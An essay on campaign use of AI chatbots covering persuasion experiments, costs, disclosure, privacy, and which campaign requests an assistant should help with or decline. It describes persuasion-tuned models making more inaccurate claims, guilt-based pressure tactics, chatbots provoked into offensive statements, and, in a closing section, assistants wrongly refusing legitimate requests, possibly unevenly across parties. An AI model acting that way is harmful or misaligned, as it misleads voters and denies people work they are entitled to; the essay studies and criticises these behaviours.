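This suggests that the challenger would do better to aim a chatbot at his 2,500 occasional supporters than at undecided voters. But signing a petition takes a minute at the end of the same session, while voting means going to the polls days or weeks later. Some of the strategies also come close to pressure. One gets people to agree to something small before asking for more, and another has them imagine regretting not acting. A chatbot can fairly tell a supporter when the polls open and help her plan the trip. If it gets her to promise to vote and then reminds her how guilty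 she will feel if she doesn't, it is manipulating her, according to the pressure account.

All these chatbots argued their case in a single session. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as people use them for longer and come to trust them. A chatbot that people consult every day could also argue for a candidate without telling them it was doing so, which would wrong them even if it didn't change their minds.

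### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims that the models made in the *Science* experiments. They used another model to rate the claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

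The team estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would raise the effect on opinion from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. The AI would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Over 10,000 conversations, the number reported in Wisconsin, the total number of inaccurate claims would be about 67,500 instead of 9,000.

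Persuasion probably depends on how many claims a model makes, and a model that has to keep making them runs out of accurate ones. The false claims themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the comparison with debaters, too, the number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of inaccurate claims participants heard had almost no bearing on whether they thought their partner had lied. A campaign therefore can't count on voters to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

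A campaign can still have a chatbot that is both accurate and fairly persuasive. The AI that tied with the coached debaters made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37 without the limits. A researcher who spends half an hour on each fact could check 40 in 20 hours, enough to answer the most common questions on several issues.

Vendors say their chatbots already stay within approved material. Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos, unlike ChatGPT, uses only data from its client. But campaign chatbots generally run on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT, and these models can misread a document or add something from their training. The approved material may also be misleading. If the challenger's file contains only the incumbent's vote against the $35 insulin cap, a chatbot that follows the file exactly will still mislead voters who ask about insulin.

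### Why a paid participant isn't a voter

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for it, but a voter who gets a campaign text can simply delete it. Voters who reply may also be unusual, perhaps because they already like the candidate or want to insult him.

Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people's attention when comparing chatbots with ads. They started with the gain in support that remained about a month after the conversation or video, which was roughly 5 points for both. They then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, which reduces 5 points to 0.05. At 5 cents a view, a campaign would pay $100 for each additional supporter.

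Meta ads inviting people to talk with a chatbot cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. Each conversation also cost about 5 cents to run, bringing the total to $3.68 per conversation. If 5 in every 100 people change their minds, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to chat reduced that figure to $53, and recruiting them from a paid survey panel reduced it to $48.

Chatbots appear to be cheaper, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter against $100 for video ads. But the team cut the video's effect by 99% and, as they acknowledge, didn't cut the chatbot's at all. If the median expert is right that the video keeps 14% of its effect, the ads cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot raises its $74 to $526. The chatbot may deserve a smaller cut, because someone who chooses to reply is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube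 video to start. But it would still need to be far more persuasive than an ad to cost as little per persuaded voter.

With texting, the cost depends mostly on how many people reply. Suppose each text costs 4 cents and each conversation another 5 cents to run.

| Share who reply | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, full survey effect | Cost per persuaded voter, 14% of the survey effect |
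|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $8.05 | $161 | $1,150 |
| 1% | $4.05 | $81 | $579 |
| 5% | $0.85 | $17 | $121 |
| 10% | $0.45 | $9 | $64 |

A vendor that promises 10% and delivers 1% has therefore understated the cost by a factor of nine. Even these figures are based on every reply leading to a full conversation. If only 15% of the people who reply stay for ten texts, and shorter exchanges persuade nobody, the cost rises from $81 to $540.

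The challenger is 540 votes short and has 6,000 undecided voters. If he texts all of them and 1% reply, he will have 60 conversations and gain 3 votes, even with the full survey effect. If 10% reply, he will gain 30. The texts would cost only a few hundred dollars plus the vendor's fee.

None of these experiments measured how an unsolicited AI text affects the opinions or votes of people who hadn't joined a study. The Meta ads came closest. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, about the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin. But Chen and colleagues assumed that those conversations were as persuasive as the ones in their surveys.

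A campaign could run a better test by waiting for a voter to reply and then randomly assigning that person to the persuasive chatbot or to one that only answers questions about how to vote. Researchers who study door-to-door canvassing similarly wait until someone opens the door. Randomizing who gets the first text wouldn't work. If Defend Our Courts had texted only a random half of its list, a 5-point effect on the 1% who replied would have changed average support in that half by 0.05 points, far too little for a survey to detect. With 10,000 replies and a follow-up survey that one person in five answers, the margin of error on the difference between the two chatbots would be about 4 points, which is precise enough to detect effects as large as those in the experiments, though not small ones.

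### Disclosure

A chatbot should disclose in its first message that it is an AI and which campaign is paying for it. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to disclose virtual assistants in the first message, and New Jersey may soon require disclosure too, according to Javaid. Elsewhere in the United States, campaigns can often decide for themselves. Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, but it doesn't seem to require it.

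A campaign's chatbot can probably say it is an AI without losing much persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot tell some participants it was an AI and others it was human, and found no difference in persuasion, either immediately or five weeks later. The experiment could have missed a drop of up to about 18% in the persuasive effect, but other studies also find that labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it noticeably less persuasive.

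These participants had already agreed to chat, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure makes people less likely to reply. Andrew Missey, co-founder of Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that some people are more inclined to reply, and talk for longer, when they know they are talking to an AI, but this is an anecdote from someone selling the product. If disclosure does reduce replies, the campaign loses conversations with people who didn't want to talk to a machine, and it had no right to trick them into doing so.

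There is less evidence on naming the sponsor, which might matter more. The participants who learned that they were talking to an AI weren't told that a candidate was paying for it, because there was no such candidate. Voters often discount arguments from the other party, as they are entitled to, so naming the campaign may well reduce the effect. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political texts a day, told Javaid that "you really can't tell who they're coming from". She could get good answers on drug prices from a chatbot and still not know who was behind it.

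The Wisconsin chatbot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant". That is better than a human name, but the phrase can also mean a secretary who works remotely, so "AI" is clearer. The challenger could write, "I'm an AI assistant for the campaign to elect the challenger. What would you like to know about his plan for drug prices? Reply STOP to end these texts." If a voter later asks whether she is talking to a person, the chatbot should tell her the truth. It should also repeat the disclosure when a conversation resumes after a few days, since people may forget or share a phone.

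Josh Justice, who runs a texting company that relies on human volunteers, told Javaid that AI texting is "a lot better" with a disclaimer but still defeats the purpose, which was to connect people. He has a competing product to sell, but his objection is reasonable where a chatbot replaces a volunteer who would have done the work. It is weaker where nobody would have replied, or where the volunteers don't speak the voter's language.

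### Answering a direct question

Omitting facts is less acceptable in a chatbot than in a one-sided ad, because people ask a chatbot questions. If someone writes, "Does she really oppose capping insulin prices?", the chatbot should answer that she voted against a $35 cap in 2023 and for a $50 cap two months later. It can then explain why the challenger prefers the lower cap. Answering only that "she voted NO on the $35 cap" would be accurate but evasive, and it would mislead someone who asked about her position.

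When the checked facts don't cover a question, the chatbot should say it doesn't know and offer to have a person reply, as Ashley did in 2023. It should refer questions about polling places and deadlines to the election office's website, because a wrong answer could keep someone from voting.

A chatbot's mistakes are worse when it speaks as the candidate. If it writes "I will never raise your property tax", it has made a promise in the candidate's name that the candidate may not know about. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a progressive texting company, told Javaid that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things", and a screenshot of a chatbot saying such things as the candidate could end a campaign. The chatbot should refer to the candidate by name, and staff should spend a day trying to provoke it before voters can use it.

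### Stopping, and what people reveal

The chatbot should treat "leave me alone" and "wrong number" the same way as "stop". Missey says Convos' software recognises such messages from context. Campaigns also shouldn't reward a chatbot for keeping people talking. Santalucia told Javaid that some people talk to Vector's agent "for hours", which he offered as a sign of success. Some may be very interested in state politics, but others are probably lonely, and a chatbot that prolongs those conversations for a candidate's benefit is exploiting them. After perhaps 20 minutes, the chatbot should answer the last question and say goodbye.

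People reveal more in a conversation than in a survey. Suppose a woman writes that her son needs insulin and that she has been skipping her own prescriptions to pay for his. The chatbot can use this to answer her, and the campaign can count her among the people worried about drug prices. But unless she agrees, the campaign shouldn't add "sick child, short of money" to her entry in the voter file or use it to choose her next ad, because she shared it to get an answer about insulin. The campaign would gain little by using it anyway, since personalisation added only 0.4 points in the largest experiment.

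The first message should link to a short explanation of who can read the replies and when the campaign will delete them, ideally soon after the election. The vendor needs to follow the same rules, or it could keep a voter's message and use it for its next client.

### A person who reads the replies

Someone on the campaign has to be responsible for what the chatbot tells people. This person should approve its facts, read a sample of conversations every week and be able to switch it off. If 1% of conversations contain a serious mistake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At two minutes each, reading them takes ten hours.

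A campaign can correct a chatbot's mistakes because the replies are recorded. If the chatbot has wrongly told people that the incumbent opposes any insulin cap, the campaign can search the transcripts, find everyone who got that answer and text them a correction. It couldn't do this for something a volunteer said on 200 doorsteps.

A campaign like Parsi's also has to read the conversations if it wants to tell voters honestly that it is listening. A weekly summary of common complaints is useful, but it won't include the one message from a man who needs a call back because his road has been flooded for a month. A campaign without ten hours a week to read replies should text fewer people.

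## Deciding which requests to help with, question or decline

Most campaign requests to an AI assistant are a sentence or two long and come from someone it has no information about. Suppose a user types, "Write a letter to the local paper from a nurse who is upset about the incumbent's insulin vote." The user might be a nurse, a volunteer helping one, or a staffer who has made her up. If the staffer made her up, the letter is a forgery, even though it could be word for word the same as one written for a real nurse.

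An assistant, or a person reviewing its work, can sort most requests by asking seven questions in this order:

1. What would the campaign be doing with this, and whom would it affect?
2. Are the claims true, and can someone trace them to a source?
3. Will readers know who is speaking and who is paying?
4. How did the campaign get any personal data, and how will it use them?
5. Is the aim to win people over or to keep them from taking part?
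6. How many people will this reach, and does a person check it first?
7. Would the answer be the same if the parties traded places?

### The nurse's letter

The letter affects the incumbent, the paper's readers, the editor who has to trust it and perhaps the nurse's patients. Here the request makes the act obvious, but a harmless-looking task can be part of a larger operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan for an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations. Editing a report is ordinary office work, so an assistant has to notice what the report is about.

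If a draft falsely claims that the incumbent opposes any cap on insulin prices, the assistant should correct it. Peter Loge, who directs a project on political ethics at George Washington University, argues in *The Power of AI is New* in Campaigns & Elections that fake images and news are wrong because they are fake, whether or not AI made them. The same standard should therefore apply when a staffer wrote the false claim and only wants the assistant to fix the grammar.

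Next, the assistant should ask whether the nurse exists and will sign the letter. If she doesn't exist, it should decline, even if every claim about the incumbent is accurate. If she does, it should check that the letter doesn't identify a patient, because in a small town a letter can easily do that by accident, even without a name. The letter passes the fifth question because it gives people a reason to vote for someone else.

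The case is harder if the user wants 30 versions of the letter for 30 real nurses. Each nurse may sincerely agree with hers, but readers will think that 30 people wrote independently. The assistant can suggest one letter with 30 signatures, which shows the same support honestly.

Finally, the assistant should imagine the same request from the incumbent's side, such as for a letter from a pharmacist who supports her. In November 2025, while the Trump administration was attacking "woke AI", Anthropic said it aimed to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth (Fortune, 2025). Equal treatment doesn't require equal results, so if the pharmacist is real and the nurse is invented, the assistant should help only with the pharmacist's letter. The test can't show which of two unequal answers is right, and an assistant could pass it by writing forgeries for both sides.

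### When to decline and when to ask

An assistant should decline to write a claim it knows is false, invent a supporter, hide a sponsor, threaten anyone, use stolen data, or help with a plan whose stated aim is to stop people voting. Any one of these is enough reason to decline, even if the answers to the other questions are good. For example, an assistant should decline to forge a letter even if only one person will read it.

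When the assistant doesn't know enough to decide, it should usually ask a question. It might ask for the roll-call record, the sponsor's name or how the campaign chose its recipients. One question is often enough if the answer would change the assistant's decision. If only part of a request is a problem, the assistant should help with the rest, for example by writing the letter without the patient's story.

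The assistant should check a request more carefully the larger its scale, but scale alone shouldn't decide whether it helps. If its answer would change with the parties swapped, it should reconsider before refusing.

People can lie when an assistant asks them questions. For example, a campaign staffer who has invented a nurse will probably say she exists, and the assistant can't verify it. Asking still helps users who hadn't thought about the issue, and a user who lies takes on more of the blame. Where a mistake would do serious harm, the assistant should ask for something it can check, such as the relevant page of the legislature's journal.

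### Fourteen requests

Two of the requests in the table come from *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* by Schneier and Sanders (2025). They expect supporters may have AI assistants write personal appeals to their friends, drawing on old emails and texts. They also report that candidates in Virginia used AI avatars to stand in for opponents who refused to debate.

The second column gives the answer that the seven questions support. The last column compares OpenAI's campaign rules with Anthropic's policy of November 2026. Neither company has ruled on these exact requests.

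| Request | Answer | Main reason | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the incumbent's votes for staff | Help | The record is public, and staff can check each vote | Both allow it |
| Draft the candidate's debate answer | Help | He speaks the words, and she can reply at once | Both allow it |
| Draft a fundraising email to 20,000 supporters | Help, after checking its claims | Readers know who is asking | OpenAI bans it |
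| Put a leaflet into Spanish | Help, and suggest a bilingual reader | The promises must stay the same | OpenAI's rules are unclear; Anthropic allows it |
| Help a real nurse with her letter | Help | It is her own view under her own name | Anthropic allows it; OpenAI probably does |
| Write to a supporter's 100 friends, using her old emails | Help if she reads and sends each message | The emails may contain her friends' secrets | OpenAI probably bans it; Anthropic allows it |
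| Write the insulin text without the $50 vote | Offer a text with both votes | The omission changes the meaning | OpenAI bans both texts; Anthropic bans the misleading one |
| Run a chatbot that names the campaign and admits it is an AI | Help, if someone reads the replies | Voters know what they are talking to | OpenAI bans it |
| Build an AI stand-in for an opponent who won't debate | Use only her recorded positions, with a clear label | Anything else puts words in her mouth | OpenAI bans it; Anthropic requires disclosure |
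| Set up "local news" sites so that chatbots repeat the campaign's claims | Decline | The sites hide their common source | Both ban it |
| Work out which voters have diabetes | Decline, and suggest a sign-up form | The voters haven't agreed to this | Both restrict it |
| Track where the incumbent sleeps | Decline, but check property and voter records | Her address matters, and her movements don't | Anthropic bans tracking; OpenAI has general privacy rules |
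| Warn her supporters that police will be checking for warrants at the polls | Decline | It frightens people away from voting | Both ban it |
| Write 30 letters from invented voters | Decline | The letters fake public support | Both ban it |

An assistant also has to follow its developer's rules, so ChatGPT should decline the fundraising email even though nothing is wrong with it. It should tell the user that OpenAI doesn't allow campaign emails, because a vague remark about election integrity would suggest the user had tried to do something dishonest.

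### An accurate ad that frightens people

In another invented race, a county commissioner voted to close one of four ambulance stations. The next winter, a man living near the closed station had a heart attack and died after waiting 31 minutes for an ambulance. The commissioner's challenger wants a television ad with a ticking clock, the widow's emergency call and the line, "Thirty-one minutes. She voted to close your ambulance station."

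Everything in the ad might be accurate, but the ad also implies that the closure caused the wait. The assistant should ask what the dispatch log shows. If ice had blocked every road into the neighbourhood, the old station wouldn't have helped, and the assistant should decline to connect the death to the vote. But if the closed station was six minutes away, the roads were clear, and the ambulance had to come from across the county, viewers near the old station have good reason to be afraid.

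Two changes would still improve the ad. The word "your" is false for people who rely on the other three stations, so the line should name the town. A single death also can't show how much longer people usually wait. If the average wait there has risen from 9 minutes to 12, the ad should include those figures so viewers don't conclude half-hour waits are normal.

The widow should decide whether the campaign uses the recording of her call, even if it is a public record. If she refuses, a narrator can give the facts instead.

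With those changes, an assistant should help, and it should give the commissioner the same help if she wants an equally frightening ad about her challenger's plan to close a second station. Anthropic's rules allow the ad. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies prohibited exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but this ad runs for everyone and doesn't single out heart patients. OpenAI's October 2026 update is a bigger obstacle because its ban on scaled campaign messaging includes video. The company might allow a script that a person reads aloud, but the policy doesn't make clear whether that would include a recorded narration.

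### A file on the opponent's husband

A researcher asks for "everything on her husband". He owns a paving company, and a search turns up a state road contract, a 2009 bankruptcy, his first wife's divorce petition and his daughter's swimming results.

The contract could matter. Suppose the company won $1.2 million of road work four months after the incumbent voted for the bill that paid for it. The assistant can compile the dates, the bids and her financial disclosures, and check whether she recused herself from related decisions. If the company submitted the lowest of five sealed bids and she had disclosed the connection, the file should include that too, because it may show that the contract was ordinary.

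An AI system compiling an opposition research file should leave out the opponent's divorce and daughter. It should also leave out the opponent's bankruptcy unless public money was involved, for example if the company failed while owing the state taxes.

The assistant often can't see what a file is for, but the scope of the request is some evidence of its purpose. Someone looking for a conflict of interest needs the contract but doesn't need to know where and when the husband goes to the gym. If the researcher writes that the incumbent "should see what we have and think about her family", the assistant should stop work on the whole file, including the public records, because the campaign is using it as a threat.

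Anthropic's rules also depend on purpose. They ban dossiers meant to harass or intimidate, and profiles of people compiled for others without the subjects' consent when this serves another prohibited use. Neither ban covers a narrow file on the contract. OpenAI's rules also allow such a file, though they restrict classifying people by personal traits.

### Forty versions for forty groups

A campaign might want 40 versions of an accurate message about insulin, each for a different group of voters. OpenAI prohibits this. Anthropic no longer bans personalised targeting outright, so an assistant following its policy has to consider which groups the campaign is targeting.

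Suppose a campaign asks an AI assistant for 40 versions of a message, each for a different group of voters. Thirty-seven of the groups are defined by town, occupation or having signed up for news on an issue. The other three are labeled "probably diabetic", "short of money" and "lonely", all inferred from shopping records. The assistant can write the 37 versions and decline the other three. It should also tell the campaign that one version may be enough, because in most experiments, messages an AI tailored without testing did no better than one good message for everyone.

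If the campaign still wants all 37 versions, the assistant should keep the sentence about the two insulin votes identical in each and change only the opening. If it reworded the claim every time, and each rewording had a 2% chance of distorting it, there would be a 53% chance that at least one version was wrong. With a fixed sentence, a staffer only has to check the claim once and can then read the openings for conflicting promises in 20 minutes.

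Campaigns are now mostly responsible for reviewing what an AI writes before they publish it. Anthropic used to class automatically generated content for outside publication as a high-risk use that required human review and disclosure that AI was used, but Rijo reports that the new policy dropped this category.

### A plan to dampen turnout

The challenger's campaign manager asks for a plan to lower turnout in the three towns where the incumbent is strongest. He suggests mailing her supporters an accurate account of her vote to close a hospital, texting them a poll that shows her far ahead, posting AI-generated pictures of long queues at polling places, and challenging the registrations of voters who seem to have moved.

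An assistant should decline the plan, including the poll, because of the plan's stated aim. It can still help with the hospital mailing, which the campaign could send to the whole district.

Suppose a campaign asks an AI system for pictures of long queues at a polling place to discourage people from voting. The pictures would be fabrications. For requests like this, OpenAI now makes ChatGPT produce cartoonish drawings instead of realistic images, so that nobody mistakes them for evidence. OpenAI still bans using the drawings to discourage voting. If the queues were real, voters would benefit from hearing about them, as long as the campaign also told them when the polling place was quiet.

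The registration challenges are the hardest part. Georgia, for example, allows one voter to challenge any number of others, and someone who has moved away may no longer be eligible. But a model that compares the voter roll with address records will also flag students, soldiers and people who share a name with someone who moved. If it flags 2,000 voters and 10% of them are eligible, 200 eligible voters may have to prove their right to vote because a campaign wanted fewer votes in their town. The assistant should decline to make this list and suggest that the manager report any real errors he knows of to the election office.

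OpenAI's rules prohibit the whole plan. Anthropic's rule on turnout covers only deception and intimidation, so it prohibits the fake pictures but perhaps not the poll or the registration challenges. An assistant that follows only the letter of that rule would help with things it has good reason to refuse.

The manager may come back ten minutes later and ask only for a text about the poll. The assistant should remember his earlier explanation and decline again. If he starts a new conversation, the assistant probably won't know what he said earlier and will write the text.

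### Whether assistants should help widely

One argument for helping with a wide range of campaign requests is that campaigning is political speech. Nobody has a constitutional right to use Claude or ChatGPT, but a few developers now provide the tools that most consultants write with. If they all banned campaign emails, they would be setting a rule for elections that no legislature had passed. Developers may also have their own interests in an election. Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*, citing The Washington Post, reports that 20 candidates in the Texas and North Carolina primaries had funding connected to AI interests, and only one lost. The funders may have picked likely winners, but opposing candidates would reasonably want rules on AI help that they can check.

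Another argument is that AI makes campaigning affordable for outsiders. Mark Meckler, a conservative organiser, told the Davis Vanguard that a candidate can now produce a network-quality commercial in a couple of hours, and predicted "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries". The arithmetic partly supports his forecast. If an ad that used to cost $20,000 now costs $200, a campaign with $100,000 saves about a fifth of its budget, while one with $50 million saves 0.04%. However, AI doesn't make airtime cheaper, and the rich campaign can afford to make and test a hundred ads.

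Schneier and Sanders give a more persuasive example from Japan. Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, used an AI avatar to answer 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream. He also revised his manifesto using hundreds of public comments. He finished fifth of 56 candidates and later won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament. These results don't show that the avatar won him votes, but an unknown candidate could never have answered that many questions himself. OpenAI's current ban on public-facing campaign chatbots would rule out such an avatar.

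Supporters of helping with most requests also point out that a campaign can easily switch to another model. After OpenAI cut off the developer of Dean.Bot in 2024, the super PAC behind it planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

*Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000), a book about lawyers, politicians and others whose work sets them against each other, lists twelve arguments a strategist might give for smearing an opponent. One is that if she doesn't do it, someone else will. Applbaum thinks this may be true but justifies very little. A stronger version is that someone else would do it more viciously, which would justify a lot if true, but he thinks it isn't.

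An AI assistant has reason to help with fairly honest requests on good conditions, because a campaign it refuses may turn to a tool with fewer safeguards. Dean.Bot, for example, told people that it was an AI, and its replacement might not have. This reasoning doesn't justify forging letters, since forging them carefully wouldn't leave readers any better off.

### The case for restriction

People who want AI systems to help with fewer campaign requests worry mainly about scale. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. Most people who want AI systems to help with more requests would accept those limits. The two sides disagree about honest messages, which OpenAI's usage policies also restrict.

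Even honest messages can do harm in large numbers. If two candidates in each of eight races send one text a day, a voter gets 16 a day. Each campaign gains a little from its own text, but together the texts make her stop reading any of them. She has an interest in hearing from candidates without having to switch off her phone, but no single campaign has much reason to protect that interest.

But banning AI from drafting those texts would hardly reduce their number. A person can write one text for 60,000 people in ten minutes, and the campaign pays about 4 cents to send each copy whoever wrote it. Limits on sending would do more. AI makes a much bigger difference when a campaign wants a separate message for every voter, thousands of simultaneous conversations or a crowd of invented supporters. Restrictions on scale are easier to defend in those cases, because the campaign couldn't have done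 the work by hand and there may be nobody reading the results.

Unequal access is another worry, because a campaign with money can buy better models, more voter data and staff who know how to use them. Banning the use of AI to mass-produce messages doesn't remove that advantage. The same campaign can hire ten writers or run a private model, while a school board candidate with a $20 subscription can do neither. Developers could instead give all campaigns the same terms and publish clear examples of what they allow.

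On balance, an assistant should help widely with honest material that a person checks, and put conditions on automated conversations. A real drawback is that if every developer did the same, voters would probably get more messages, perhaps before they had adapted to AI, as OpenAI fears.

### Whether an assistant can act like a lawyer

A campaign might say that an assistant should simply be its advocate, just as a defence lawyer argues for a client she may think is guilty and leaves the other side to the prosecutor. On this view, the assistant can leave the opposing incumbent to defend herself.

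Some accounts of legal ethics give lawyers a great deal of freedom. Daniel Markovits argues in *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008) that partisan lawyers lie and cheat for their clients, and that they have professional duties to do things that would be immoral for anyone else. In *Integrity and the Incongruities of Justice* (2010), Zipursky quotes his claim that these duties survive the rules meant to limit them, and complains that the claim ends a chapter that was supposed to examine whether this description of lawyers is fair. Lawyers' actual rules are also stricter than Markovits's account suggests. An American lawyer may not knowingly offer false evidence, so even an AI that faithfully copied a lawyer couldn't write the invented nurse's letter.

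Markovits explains lawyers' partisanship by a division of labour between lawyer and judge. In court, a judge can exclude unfair evidence, the other side can cross-examine witnesses, and jurors must hear both sides. No judge reviews a campaign text, the opponent may never see it, and voters can delete the opponent's reply unread. The standard defences of partisanship are open to dispute even for lawyers in court. Wasserman, in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, calls David Luban's book *Lawyers and Justice* a "devastating critique" of them.

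Applbaum asks anyone who defends partisan tactics to explain exactly how they lead to a good result overall. A campaign can do this for a one-sided but accurate ad, because the opponent answers it, reporters check it and voters compare the two sides. Nobody can properly answer a forged letter from a nurse who doesn't exist, so a campaign can't give the same explanation for sending one.

Applbaum also doubts that working for a client changes much for the people a tactic harms. He imagines a country called Badland, where selfish people cheat each other. In neighbouring Roland, everyone appoints a trustee, and the trustees do the same cheating on each other's behalf. They are proud of their loyalty, but their victims are no better off. As he points out, a promise to wrong someone has no moral force, so a trustee can't excuse the cheating by saying she gave her word. An AI assistant can't excuse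 it by pointing to its instructions either.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the role, not the person, did the harm, which Applbaum calls the "no-hands solution". AI makes this especially tempting because the staffer can blame the model while the developer blames the staffer. Loge says responsible consultants should make sure a person stands behind the final speech or ad, which at least leaves someone to answer for it.

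Another part of the lawyer's role is easier to defend: she is supposed to put aside her own opinion of whether the client deserves to win. Applbaum is wary of this because it can also exclude moral objections that someone ought to act on. An assistant can and should ignore any view about which candidate would govern better while still considering harm to the people who will read what it writes.

An assistant can act as a limited advocate by choosing the client's best arguments, leaving the opponent to defend herself and keeping the client's plans confidential. Applbaum argues that an institution can be right to allow something that is still wrong to do, so a campaign that wants the assistant to go further can't justify it just by saying the law allows it.

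### The cost of refusing too much

Refusing anything doubtful, which a cautious developer might think safest, can turn away more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 campaign requests and 1% of them are harmful. If it declines 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate ones, it turns away 95 harmful requests and 198 legitimate ones.

| | Helped | Declined | Total |
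|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,707 | 293 | 10,000 |

The assistant is right about 98% of the time, but about 68% of its refusals are mistakes. It would score 96.5% on a test like Anthropic's, which has 300 harmful and 300 legitimate prompts. That score would make the problem easy to miss, because harmful requests are a much smaller share of what real users send.

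The true share of harmful requests may be even lower than 1%. Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations contained about 0.4 requests that broke the election rules for every 100 conversations about elections or voting. If the share were 0.4% instead of 1%, about 84% of the refusals would be mistakes. But the sample contained only about five violations, and campaign professionals may make a different mix of requests from ordinary users.

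Stopping one set of forged letters may well justify refusing two people who wanted help with a speech, so these numbers don't prove that the assistant refuses too much. But the tradeoff can get much worse if the developer makes the assistant stricter. Suppose the developer raises the share of harmful requests it declines from 95% to 99%, and wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 10%. The assistant stops four more harmful requests and refuses 792 more legitimate ones, or 198 for each additional harmful request it stops. Some of the four users will get what they want from another model. The legitimate users can switch too, but a candidate without staff may not know that another model would help, or may conclude that she did something wrong.

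Wrongful refusals can also favour one party. If half the legitimate requests came from each party, and the assistant refused 3% of one party's and 1% of the other's, the overall rate would still be 2%.

Asking questions can reduce the number of mistakes, but it lets some harmful requests through. If the assistant asks a question in all 293 cases before deciding, perhaps 150 of the 198 legitimate users give a good answer and get help a minute later. If 10 of the 95 harmful users lie convincingly, the number of harmful requests that succeed rises from 5 to 15. This is a good trade when the worst outcome is a misleading adjective in a leaflet, but not when the request is for a message about where and when to vote. For those messages, the assistant should rely on the election office's website instead of the user's word.
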